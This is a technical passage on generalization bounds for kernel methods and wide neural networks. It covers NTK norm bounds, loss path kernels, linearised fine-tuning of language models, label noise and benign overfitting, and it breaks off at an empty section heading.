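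The gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if neuron r is on for x, and zero otherwise. The NTK at the start of training is therefore xᵀx′ times the share of neurons that are on for both inputs. As m grows, this share approaches the probability that a random Gaussian vector has a positive inner product with both x and x′. For two inputs at angle θ that probability is (π − θ)/2π, which gives the limiting kernel matrix

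H∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢᵀxⱼ)) / 2π.

The diagonal entries are 1/2. Two images with cosine similarity 0.9 have an entry of 0.385, and orthogonal images have an entry of 0. All eigenvalues are positive if no two inputs are parallel.

So s = yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y depends on the inputs only through their inner products. The theorem says that if the network is wide enough and trains for long enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the initial weights,

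0-1 error ≤ √(2s/n) + O(√(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n)),

where λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of H∞. The width m does not appear in the bound, so adding more neurons does not make it worse.

The first step of the proof is to find how far the weights move. Let Z be the matrix whose i-th column is the gradient at xᵢ at the start of training, so that H = ZᵀZ is the kernel matrix. If the gradients stayed fixed and the initial output were zero, the training residuals y − f after k steps would be (I − ηH)ᵏy, and the next step would add ηZ(I − ηH)ᵏy to the weights. Summing over all steps gives a total movement of ZH⁻¹y, whose squared length is

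yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

The kernel complexity is thus the squared distance that the weights travel. Much of the full proof shows that the actual gradients change too little to affect this result.

The same formula explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. The part of y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ is multiplied by 1 − ηλᵢ at each step, so fitting it takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/λᵢ. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels of two image data sets lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them.

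The second step bounds the Rademacher complexity of all networks whose weights are within distance B of their starting point. If no neuron's weights move far, few neurons switch on or off for any training input. As long as the same neurons stay on, the output is linear in the weights, and the earlier calculation for a ball of functions applies. The trace of H is about n/2, so the complexity is about B/√(2n). Doubling this and setting B = √s gives √(2s/n).

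Because s depends on the data, the proof also needs the inequality to hold for all integer radii at once. It then bounds the 0-1 error using a loss that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin 1.

The theorem does not specify the constant in the second term, but most of it can be found in the proof. Incomplete training, rounding up the radius and finite width together add at most 5/√n, and the usual term for sampling error and the list of radii is added to this. With s = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the leading term is 0.14 and these two additions are about 0.05 and 0.06, so the bound is about 0.25.

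### Random labels and learnable functions

To test the leading term, √(2s/n), Arora and colleagues took two classes of images from MNIST and two from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. Each task had 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. They trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons until the training loss converged, then repeated this with a growing share of the training and test labels replaced by coin flips. As that share grew, the leading term rose and closely followed the trend in the test error.

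The bound and the test error must differ in value, at least when most labels are random. If every label is a coin flip, the test error is 1/2. But H∞ has trace n/2, so the average of s over random labels is at least 2n, and s = 2n gives √(2s/n) = 2. The experiment supports using s to tell easier labels from harder ones on the same inputs, but not to estimate the error.

Arora and colleagues also showed that s stays bounded for some kinds of target function, however large the sample. If the labels are yᵢ = α(βᵀxᵢ)ᵖ, where p is 1 or an even number, then

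√s ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ.

The proof writes the entries of H∞ as a power series in t = xᵢᵀxⱼ:

t/4 + (1/2π)(t² + t⁴/6 + …).

Each power of t is a kernel, and its RKHS contains the polynomials of that degree. Since H∞ is at least as large as any one term of the series, the norm needed to fit the labels with H∞ is no larger than the norm needed with that term alone. For a linear function, the first term gives s ≤ 4α²‖β‖². If |α|‖β‖ = 10, then s is at most 400, and at n = 10,000 the leading term of the bound is at most 0.28.

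The result leaves out cubes and higher odd powers because the series has no such terms. The terms are missing because the neurons have no bias, a trainable constant inside each neuron. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, compute the kernel with a bias and find that polynomials of every degree then have a positive eigenvalue when inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere.

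Sums of learnable functions are also learnable, because the √s of a sum is at most the sum of its terms' √s values. For a quadratic function xᵀAx, √s is at most 6 times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A. For cos(βᵀx) − 1, it is at most 3‖β‖sinh(‖β‖), which grows exponentially with the frequency ‖β‖ and is about 1,100 at ‖β‖ = 5. The paper's list of examples gives these two expressions, without their constants, as limits on s, but they must be squared because they limit √s.

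For classification, these results apply only if the function equals +1 or −1 at every training input.

### How wide the network has to be

The bound does not depend on the width, but the theorem holds only for networks that meet strict conditions:

- The inputs have length 1, and training changes only the first layer.
- The initial scale κ is at most of order λ₀δ/n, and the learning rate is at most of order λ₀/n².
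- The width is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ.

The theorem does not state the polynomial for the required width. It relies on an earlier convergence result by Simon Du and colleagues, which requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³). At n = 10,000, the n⁶ factor alone is 10²⁴.

A less extreme requirement comes from one of the error terms in the complexity bound, 2R²√m/κ, where R is the furthest any single neuron moves. The output at an input of length 1 cannot change by more than the total distance the weights move. To fit ±1 labels from an output near zero, the weights must therefore move a total distance of about 1 or more, so R is at least about 1/√m and the error term is at least about 2/(κ√m). In the image experiments, m was 10,000 and κ was 0.01, so the term was at least about 2. The proof therefore gives no useful guarantee for the networks in the paper's own experiments.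 If the weights move a distance of 10, as they would for s = 100, reducing the term to 0.01 at the same κ requires about four trillion neurons.

The proof needs these widths, but real networks may behave like kernel regression at much smaller ones. The theorem provides no way to check this, so it would have to be checked separately. Anyone who needs a guarantee can use the minimum-norm interpolant for H∞ instead of the network. It has the same leading term, and the uniform bound covers it with explicit constants and no dependence on width.

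### What happens as the sample grows

Su and Yang object that it is unclear how Arora and colleagues' bound scales with n. The length of y grows like √n, and H∞ changes with every new input. If y may be any vector of length √n, it could lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. Then s = n/λ_min, and the leading term is √(2/λ_min). The average eigenvalue of H∞ is 1/2, so λ_min is at most 1/2 and this term is at least 2 for every n. In their numerical example with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, 1/√λ_min does not approach zero as n grows.

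This objection is a weak criticism of the certificate. No valid bound can shrink for every possible set of labels, because the labels might be assigned at random. The bound is computed from the observed labels and remains valid even if s is large. The objection is much stronger against using the theorem to predict that more data will help, because that prediction needs an assumption about the target function, such as the polynomial form above.

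More damagingly, they prove that as n grows, the eigenvalues of H∞/n approach a fixed sequence that tends to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue also tends to zero. The training speed that Simon Du and colleagues guarantee depends on this eigenvalue, so the guaranteed speed tends to zero too.

The required width also depends on λ_min, which a single pair of similar inputs can make very small. If two images have cosine similarity 0.99, their entry in H∞ is 0.473, so λ_min is at most 0.5 − 0.473, or about 0.027. The factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the width is then at least 1.8 million. Adding more inputs doesn't help, because it never raises the smallest eigenvalue.

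Su and Yang avoid λ_min by assuming that the target function lies in the span of finitely many eigenspaces of the limiting kernel. A width of order n log n is then enough for the root-mean-square training error to fall to order 1/√n, at a speed that does not depend on n. Training stops after order log n steps. The theorem covers only the training error, and its constants depend on the target's eigenvalues, but it shows that the n⁶ requirement comes largely from demanding a perfect fit to arbitrary labels.

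### Deep networks and the loss path kernel

Cao and Gu extended the approach to deep networks in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They train all the layers with stochastic gradient descent and logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))). As restated by Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, the bound is of order

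L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where Θ is the NTK matrix of the full network and L is the number of layers. It still requires inputs of length 1 and a fully connected network of extreme width.

Chen and colleagues wanted a bound for networks of ordinary width, whose NTK changes during training. Their 2023 paper defines a kernel on labelled examples z = (x, y) by following the loss gradients along the whole path of the weights:

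K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇ℓ(w(t), z), ∇ℓ(w(t), z′)⟩ dt.

This "loss path kernel" comes directly from the chain rule. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the weights move along the negative average gradient of the training losses. The loss on any example z therefore changes at a rate of −(1/n)Σ⟨∇ℓ(w(t), z), ∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)⟩. Integrating from 0 to T gives

ℓ(w(T), z) = ℓ(w(0), z) − (1/n) Σ K_T(z, zᵢ).

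So the final loss is exactly the initial loss plus a weighted sum of kernel bumps, at any width and for any architecture whose loss is continuously differentiable. Averaging this equation over the training examples shows that the squared RKHS norm of the sum equals the drop in training loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the norm is at most 1.

A norm of at most 1 is small, but the kernel depends on the training data, so the bound has to cover the kernel from every possible training set, just as it has to cover every possible choice of a tuned kernel. Chen and colleagues bound the complexity of this larger class in two ways and use the smaller value. One of the two bounds is the largest average difference in loss, over the training examples, between two networks trained on different samples.

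They computed the bound for a network with 100 hidden neurons that learned to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart from 1,000 MNIST images, and compared it with older bounds:

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| VC dimension (based on how many inputs the networks can label in every possible way) | 55,957 |
| Spectral norms of the weight matrices | 140.7 |
| NTK bound of Cao and Gu, for an infinitely wide network | 1.44 |
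| Loss path kernel, largest value over 100 sampled training sets | 0.03 |
| Loss path kernel, extrapolated to all training sets | 0.06 |

The first three values are rough because they were calculated with all unspecified constants set to 1. Chen and colleagues also trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons for the comparison with Cao and Gu. For that network, the last two values are 0.026 and 0.08.

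The value of 0.03 is not a guarantee, because the theorem needs the largest value over all possible training sets, and the largest value among 100 of them can only underestimate it. Extrapolating with an extreme-value distribution fitted to the observed maxima doubles the estimate. The procedure also needs many more labelled examples than the 1,000 used to train the classifier. MNIST has only about 13,000 training images of these two digits, so the 100 training sets of 1,000 images must have overlapped heavily. This overlap probably makes the networks look more alike than they would if each were trained on fresh data.

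The bound also doubles the complexity of 0.03 and adds the sampling term, which is 0.13 at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The bound is therefore the training loss plus about 0.19. Every mistake has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so we divide by 0.69 to bound the 0-1 error. Even with zero training loss, that bound would be 0.27, or 0.36 with the extrapolated complexity. Both values are still below 1/2, which none of the older bounds in the table achieves.

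The paper also uses a simplified version of the bound to choose network architectures, a task that doesn't require a guarantee. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 architectures, trained each for two epochs (passes through the data), and picked the one with the lowest estimated loss. On CIFAR-10 this gave an average accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 94.4% for the best architecture in the search space.

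### A version that needs only the training set

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, removed the need for extra training sets. They show that replacing one training example changes the final weights by an amount proportional to 1/n, provided that the loss and its gradient change smoothly with the weights. Kernels from different training sets are then usually close to one another, and the one from the actual training set can stand in for the rest. The main term of the new bound is

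Γ = (2/n) √(drop in training loss) × √(Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)‖² dt).

This has the same form as the kernel bound we started with, a norm multiplied by the square root of a trace, and one can compute it during training by recording gradient norms. Networks that fit their data quickly have a smaller Γ, because the gradients shrink once the losses are low. For regression with a fixed kernel, started from zero, Chen and colleagues recover the familiar result that Γ is at most √(s/n) if k(x, x) = 1 and the labels are ±1.

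Their version for wide networks is less useful because it replaces s with the condition number of the NTK matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For ±1 labels and an initial output near zero, the bound on Γ after long training is √(2λ_max/λ_min). This is at least √2, so the bound is always vacuous, even for labels with a very small s.

When ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, was trained on all of CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, Γ closely followed the gap between test loss and training loss. In a smaller experiment with cat and dog photographs, Γ also rose with the share of random labels.

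However, Γ is only part of the bound. For stochastic training, the theorem adds a remainder of order T/√n, which the plots omit. Here T is the training time in the continuous version of the algorithm. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so T/√n reaches 1 when T is about 224, before counting any constants or logarithms. For full-batch training of a non-convex loss, the remainder is of order √(T/n) or smaller, and it stops shrinking with n if T grows in proportion to n. The smoothness assumption also rules out ReLU activations, which a standard ResNet-18 uses. The experiment shows that Γ is a good indicator of overfitting, which could help in deciding when to stop training, but it doesn't certify the ResNet's error.

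### Why a fixed kernel misses feature learning

The kernel H∞ depends only on the angles between inputs, so it treats every direction in input space alike. Many targets, however, depend on only a few directions. Suppose the labels depend on x only through t = βᵀx, where β is an unknown unit vector. In d dimensions, |t| is about 1/√d for a typical input of length 1, so α must be about d^(p/2) for the function αtᵖ to have outputs of size about 1. The proof of the learnability result then gives s ≤ 4d for a linear function and s ≤ 2π(p − 1)²dᵖ for even p.

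The leading term √(2s/n) is below 1/2 only when n is more than 8s. If s reaches its limit, the numbers for d = 100 are:

| Degree p | Limit on s | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 5.7 billion | 45 billion |

The true s could be lower than these limits, but the growth with d is not just a weakness of the proof. Chen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that kernel methods need on the order of dᵖ examples to learn a polynomial of degree p in this kind of problem.

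A network of ordinary width can do better by turning its neurons towards β early in training, which leaves it with an effectively one-dimensional problem. This is an example of feature learning, which the NTK limit excludes because each neuron barely moves and the kernel never changes.

The 2025 paper examines this for labels of the form g(βᵀx) plus noise, with Gaussian inputs. How hard it is to find β depends on the "information exponent" e of g, which is the lowest degree with a non-zero coefficient in g's Hermite expansion. The exponent e is at most the degree p. For a network studied by Bietti and colleagues, Γ becomes small once n exceeds about d^(e/2 + 2). With d = 100, p = 6 and e = 2, this is about 10⁶ examples, compared with 10¹² for a kernel method.

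That comparison makes the network look better than it should, for two reasons. First, a small Γ means only that training and test loss are close, not that either is low. Bietti and colleagues' guarantee that training finds β requires more data, at least about d^(e+2) examples (100 million here) with the penalty that makes Γ small. Second, all the neurons in their network share a single trainable direction, so the design builds in the assumption that only one direction matters. The advantage over a fixed kernel is still large, but this analysis doesn't show that a general-purpose network would achieve it.

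We can still use learned features in a norm bound if we split the data, as for other learned kernels. We train the network on one half, use its gradients at the trained weights to define the kernel, and compute s on the other half. If the network has learned useful features, s should be much smaller than under H∞. The guarantee applies to the minimum-norm interpolant of the second half, not to the trained network.

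### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task with a relatively small amount of extra training. This is a more promising setting for a fixed kernel, because the model has already learned features and its weights may not need to move far. If θ₀ denotes the pretrained weights, the linearised model is

f̄(x) = f(θ₀, x) + ⟨∇f(θ₀, x), θ − θ₀⟩,

and training it is kernel regression with the NTK at θ₀.

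The approximation does not always hold. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning with a suitable text prompt can behave like kernel regression under certain conditions. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports that these results also include cases where it does not.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to keep the weights close to θ₀. For squared loss, they prove that the weights move by at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ after training time t. Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t. They also bound the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models, but that bound still grows with t, however large λ is. It also depends on constants that limit how quickly the model's outputs and gradients can change near θ₀, which are hard to determine for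 a real language model.

The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small low-rank corrections to selected weight matrices. The two tasks were classifying the sentiment of a text (SST-2) and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). The "gap" is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearised version.

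| Penalty λ | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 1.28 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 1.06 | 74.6% |

The table only partly supports Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' conclusion that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy. The weights stayed closer to θ₀ as the penalty grew, but on SST-2, every penalty they tried from 0.1 to 2 left a larger gap between the models than no penalty. At λ = 10, the gap was 18% smaller on SST-2 and 24% smaller on CoLA, with almost no loss of accuracy. At λ = 50, accuracy on CoLA fell by five percentage points and most of the gap remained.

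They also propose the condition number of the NTK matrix, computed from 32 training examples before fine-tuning, as a predictor of performance. The theorem behind this proposal bounds only the training error. In their experiments, the condition number tended to be higher for tasks with lower accuracy, but it is little help in choosing which layers to fine-tune for a given task. On the IMDb film reviews, changing the selected layers raised the condition number from 179 to 5,899 but lowered accuracy only from 89.56% to 89.50%.

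None of this bounds the error on new data, but the tools we already have can give a norm bound for two-class tasks. The pretrained model is a fixed function as long as its training data did not include the fine-tuning examples, and adding a fixed function to every member of a class leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. The linearised model therefore only has to correct the pretrained model's errors, rᵢ = yᵢ − f(θ₀, xᵢ). The relevant complexity is rᵀK⁻¹r, where r is the vector of these errors and K is the NTK matrix at θ₀. This could be very small if the pretrained model's outputs are already close to the labels.

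The bound would hold for the linearised model but would not carry over to the fine-tuned network, because Rahimi Afzal and colleagues limit the gap between the two only on the training inputs. Someone who needs the guarantee would have to deploy the linearised model.

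## Testing the bound on noisy labels and exact fits

All of these bounds depend on how hard the labels are to fit, and wrong labels make fitting harder. Suppose each input has a correct label, and labelling mistakes flip each one independently with probability p. On new data with the same kind of mistakes, no classifier can have an error below p. A classifier with error e against the correct labels has error p + (1 − 2p)e against the noisy ones, so if p is known, a bound on either error gives a bound on the other.

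### A floor that more data cannot lower

Let y be the vector of correct labels. A noisy label has mean (1 − 2p)yᵢ and variance 1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p). Because the flips are independent, the average of s over the flips is

E[s] = (1 − 2p)² yᵀK⁻¹y + 4p(1 − p) tr(K⁻¹).

When k(x, x) = 1, tr(K⁻¹) is at least n, as we found for random labels. So E[s] is at least 4p(1 − p)n, and the leading term 2√(s/n) is at least about 4√(p(1 − p)) for any n. This lower limit is 0.13 at p = 0.1% and 0.40 at p = 1%. It passes 1/2 at about p = 1.6% and 1 at about p = 6.7%. With the sampling term included, the bound at n = 10,000 exceeds 1/2 once p reaches about 1.3%.

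This result concerns the average of s, but individual samples rarely fall far below it. By Liang and Recht's identity, each new example adds to s at least the squared error of the previous interpolant's prediction, and no prediction of a noisy label has an expected squared error below 4p(1 − p). A Chernoff bound on these additions shows that with a flip rate of p = 1% and n = 10,000, s is above 298 in at least 95% of samples. A small s is therefore also evidence that the labels are fairly clean. For example, if s is 200 at this sample size, a flip rate of 1% is implausible.

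A hard-margin SVM lowers this floor but does not remove it. The SVM's expected error is at most its expected squared norm divided by the sample size n, and its error cannot be below p. Its squared norm must therefore average at least pn, which makes the main term of the uniform bound at least about 2√p, or 0.20 at p = 1%.

Real kernels usually give values well above the floor, because tr(K⁻¹) equals n only when K is the identity matrix. In the earlier example, n is 10,000, nine eigenvalues are 1,000 and the rest are about 0.1. If the correct labels lie entirely along the top nine eigenvectors, s is 10 without noise. Flipping 1% of the labels raises s to about 3,960, so the norm grows twentyfold and the leading term rises from 0.06 to 1.26.

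### Large norms with small errors

For the Gaussian kernel, Belkin and colleagues proved that the norm eventually grows much faster than this floor. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, the labels are noisy on some part of it, and f has a margin of at least t > 0 on every training example. Then with high probability

‖f‖ > A exp(Bn^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that do not depend on n.

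The proof uses a uniform bound on the gap between training loss and true loss to derive a lower bound on R. The capacity of the ball of radius R is measured by its fat-shattering dimension V, the largest number of inputs at which functions in the ball can go above or below chosen thresholds, by at least γ, in every combination. The gap is at most C₁γ + C₂√(V/n). The loss is a hinge loss that reaches zero at margin t, so the training loss of f is zero. Noise keeps the true loss above some positive number, so V must be at least proportional to n. But for a Gaussian kernel V is at most of order (log(R/γ))^d, and solving for R gives the exponential lower bound.

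Any bound that grows as a power of the norm therefore diverges. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues point out that these include a non-zero accuracy parameter, so they don't apply to interpolants.

For high-dimensional data, however, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem, which is uninformative at ordinary sample sizes. For images with 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.009 at n = 1,000 and 1.012 at n = 10,000, so the predicted growth depends almost entirely on the unknown constant B.

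The first experiment used inputs with 50 coordinates. The first coordinate came from a normal distribution centred at 0 for one class and at 10 for the other, and the remaining 49 were uniform noise. The classes barely overlap, so a threshold on the first coordinate is almost perfect. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm of the fitted Gaussian-kernel classifiers more than tenfold. Their test error was still about 1%, which Belkin and colleagues describe as optimal. (They define noise as redrawing labels at random, which for two classes flips only half of them, so by that definition the optimum would be 0.5%.) With 10% noise, the classifiers were slightly worse than optimal.

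In a second experiment the class centres were two standard deviations apart, so even the best classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. Extra label noise made little difference to the norm, as the formula for E[s] would suggest, because the labels were already noisy. Real data showed the same contrast. On MNIST, where most digits are easy to read, 1% noise raised the norm significantly. On TIMIT, a speech data set where the best systems of the time misclassified over 30% of sounds, even 10% noise changed it only marginally. The reported norms are lower limits, because the linear systems were too badly conditioned to solve accurately.

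The test error of interpolants stayed close to the optimum even at extreme noise levels. When 80% of MNIST labels were redrawn at random among the ten classes, the best possible error was about 72%, compared with 90% for guessing. Interpolants came close to 72%, especially with the Laplace kernel.

Random labels were also much harder to fit with one kernel than with the other. The table gives the number of passes through the data needed to reach zero classification error.

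| Data set | Laplace, true labels | Laplace, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

Despite this difference, the two kernels had similar test errors, with and without added noise. Noise that is harder to fit with a given kernel inflates s more, but this difficulty was a poor guide to how much the noise harmed predictions.

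These results are consistent with the norm bound, which is still true but vacuous when it exceeds 1. They show that a vacuous bound is weak evidence that a classifier has a high error rate.

### Whether a better bound is possible

When labels are noisy, even a sharper bound would have to fall in a narrow range to be useful. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, considers a two-class problem in which a large share of the labels is random. If that share is 80%, the smallest possible error on similar data is 0.4 and guessing gives 0.5, so a valid and useful bound can overestimate the smallest possible error by a factor of at most 1.25. Our leading term is at least 1.96 at that noise level. Belkin doubts that any ordinary measure of capacity could reflect the noise level so precisely.

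*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that uniform bounds can fail even when every label is correct. In its simplest example, each input has two parts. The first part, 2yu, determines the label y, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in far more than n dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. One step of gradient descent from zero gives a linear classifier with weights Σ yᵢxᵢ.

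On a new example, the first part contributes 4 to the margin and the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training example, the noise also overlaps with its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32. If we reverse the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the margins fall to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric.

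Any uniform bound on the absolute difference between training error and true error therefore fails. We may exclude a small fraction of samples, but they must be the same samples for every classifier. Some classifier's reversed sample always remains, and on that sample the classifier's training error differs from its true error by nearly 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with tiny true error. The norm bound also fails, because its main term is about 1.9 at every n.

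Nagarajan and Kolter also trained five-layer networks on MNIST. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4. In the NTK limit that distance is √s, so a bound based on √(s/n) would shrink no faster than n^(−0.1). However, these networks were not in that limit, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that this argument does not rule out the guarantees people want. In the example, a good classifier looks bad on an unlucky sample, but to certify a classifier we only need to rule out that a bad one looks good.

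They prove a different negative result, for linear regression with noisy labels, about bounds on the excess squared error that depend only on the learned function, n and δ. The result assumes that the bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and worsens by at most a constant factor when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. For most n, there is then a distribution on which the minimum-norm interpolant's excess error is at most of order 1/√n, while the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

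The proof compares two distributions that lead to the same learned functions. In the first, there are only 2n different inputs, and each draw comes with a fresh noisy label. A sample that covers about half of these inputs contains roughly a third of them exactly once. At those inputs the interpolant repeats a single noisy label, so its excess error stays above a constant. In the second distribution, the inputs are Gaussian in about n² dimensions and never repeat. The interpolant fits the noise at the training inputs, but new inputs are too far away for this to affect the error much. Since the learned function and the sample size are the same in both cases, a bound that is valid for the first must be loose for the second.

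### A bound that covers only exact fits

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, showed that a norm bound can still explain some interpolants of noisy data. Their bound covers only the functions in the ball that fit the sample exactly. Nagarajan and Kolter's reversed sample therefore does not affect the bound, because the classifier does not fit that sample.

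For linear regression with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ and Gaussian noise, they prove that with high probability every interpolant of norm at most B satisfies

squared error ≤ (1 + γ) B² tr(Σ)/n,

where γ tends to zero as n grows. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* had conjectured a bound of this form. The factor in front has to approach 1, since the squared error cannot be below the noise variance σ² and a factor of 2 would leave the bound at 2σ² or more.

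For kernels, setting tr(Σ) = 1 (which corresponds to k(x, x) = 1) and B² = s would turn the bound into s/n. With label flips, s/n is at least 4p(1 − p), which is the smallest squared error that any function can have on such labels. Every mistake has a squared error of at least 1, so at p = 1% the lowest possible bound on the 0-1 error would be 0.04 instead of 0.40. The norm therefore does reflect the noise level, which Belkin doubted, and most of the looseness comes from the factor 2 and the square root in 2√(s/n).

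A refinement removes a few strong directions from Σ and uses only the trace of the rest. In the example with nine large eigenvalues, flipping 1% of the labels gives s/n = 0.396. Removing the nine strong directions leaves a trace of 0.1, and multiplying this by s/n gives 0.0396, which equals the noise variance.

The refinement also shows when overfitting is "benign", meaning that an interpolant of noisy labels still approaches the best possible error. There must be few strong directions compared with n and far more weak directions than n, so that the noise spreads thinly over the weak ones. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small enough that the signal dominates. Bartlett and other colleagues had found nearly the same conditions without using a norm bound.

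Koehler and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with Bartlett and Long's because their bound uses the training error, and the earlier theorem covers only bounds that don't. In the distribution with only 2n inputs, repeated inputs carry conflicting labels, so no function fits the sample exactly. The training error can therefore distinguish the two cases, which the learned function alone cannot do. The earlier theorem also concerns excess error, and converting their bound into one on excess error requires knowing σ².

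This is a good defence of norms as an explanation, but it is not a usable certificate. Kernel features and ±1 labels are not Gaussian. For general data, Koehler and colleagues cite an earlier bound of almost the same form, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. Even for Gaussian data, the proof allows a constant of up to 66 in γ. With one strong direction and δ = 0.05, a constant of 66 keeps γ above 1 until n reaches about 32,000.

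Liang and Recht bound the average error by E[s]/n. Their bound needs no Gaussian assumption and also holds for squared error with noisy labels. But it uses the full trace, so it is 0.396 in the example.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

The conditions for benign overfitting require many weak directions, which a fixed kernel on low-dimensional inputs does not provide. Li, Zhang and Lin proved in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (2023) that when such a kernel interpolates noisy labels, its error falls slowly, if at all, as the sample grows. They assume a fixed dimension, kernel eigenvalues that decay like i^(−β), and a technical condition on the eigenfunctions. For every ε > 0 and large enough n, the expected squared distance between the interpolant and the average label is at least of order σ²n^(−ε). The result covers the Laplace kernel and the NTK on a sphere, but not the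 Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues decay faster.

The proof starts from ridge regression, where the error caused by noise is about σ²μ^(−1/β)/n for a penalty nμ. Reducing the penalty can only increase this error. The formula remains accurate down to values of μ just above n^(−β), where it gives an error close to σ². The interpolant has no penalty, so its error from noise must be at least as large. Li and colleagues note that this does not prove that the error stays above a constant. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, proved that it does for stricter measures of error, which also penalise some of the roughness of the difference between the learned and true functions.

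*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema et al., 2026) gives a positive constant as a lower bound on excess ordinary error. The paper measures functions by the size of their derivatives up to order k. When k is within a certain range, every interpolant whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum has an excess error that stays above this constant as n grows. The norm of the Laplace RKHS is of this type, with k = (d + 1)/2, which is within the range for odd d from 3 upwards.

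Their proof builds an interpolant from separate bumps, one around each training input, which gives an upper limit on the smallest norm an interpolant can have. A function within that limit cannot change too steeply, so around a mislabelled input that is well separated from its neighbours, it stays wrong over a region whose radius is comparable to the distance between inputs. Together, these regions cover a constant share of the space. For the Laplace kernel, the same construction shows that s is at most of order n^(1 + 1/d), so under label noise s grows at least like n but not much faster. The exponential growth under the Gaussian kernel comes from that kernel's extreme smoothness.

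The interpolants of Belkin and colleagues did well despite these theorems, probably mainly because a wrong label does much less damage in high dimensions. Belkin illustrates this with a simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle, where one of the d + 1 corners has the wrong label. If we interpolate linearly between the corners, the prediction is wrong only in a smaller simplex around that corner, which has a fraction 2^(−d) of the volume. That is half the volume in one dimension, about 0.1% in ten, and less than one part in 10¹⁴ in fifty. The experiments used synthetic data with 50 coordinates and images with 784 pixels.

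In a fixed dimension, the theorems apply once n is large enough, but none of them gives a practical value for that n. It would have to be astronomically large for the inputs to fill a 50-dimensional space densely. Li and colleagues cite work by Liang and Rakhlin, among others, showing that kernel interpolation can succeed when the dimension grows with n. Yang concludes that the evidence suggests benign overfitting requires high dimension. This explanation is less certain for MNIST, because handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

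The harm from interpolation is also easier to overlook when noise is low. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is wrong on about 2p(1 − p) of new noisy labels when n is large and the correct label rarely changes between neighbours. At p = 1%, its error is 2% instead of the optimal 1%. At p = 40%, its error is 48%, almost as bad as guessing, so the experiments with heavy corruption are stronger evidence that interpolation was nearly harmless in those experiments.

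Karhadkar and colleagues cite an exception from a 2023 result by Haas and others, which is that kernel interpolation can approach the best possible error even in low dimensions if the bandwidth is chosen appropriately. The earlier kernel with a broad part and a very narrow part suggests how this can work, because the narrow part can absorb the noise.

### Regularise and count the mistakes

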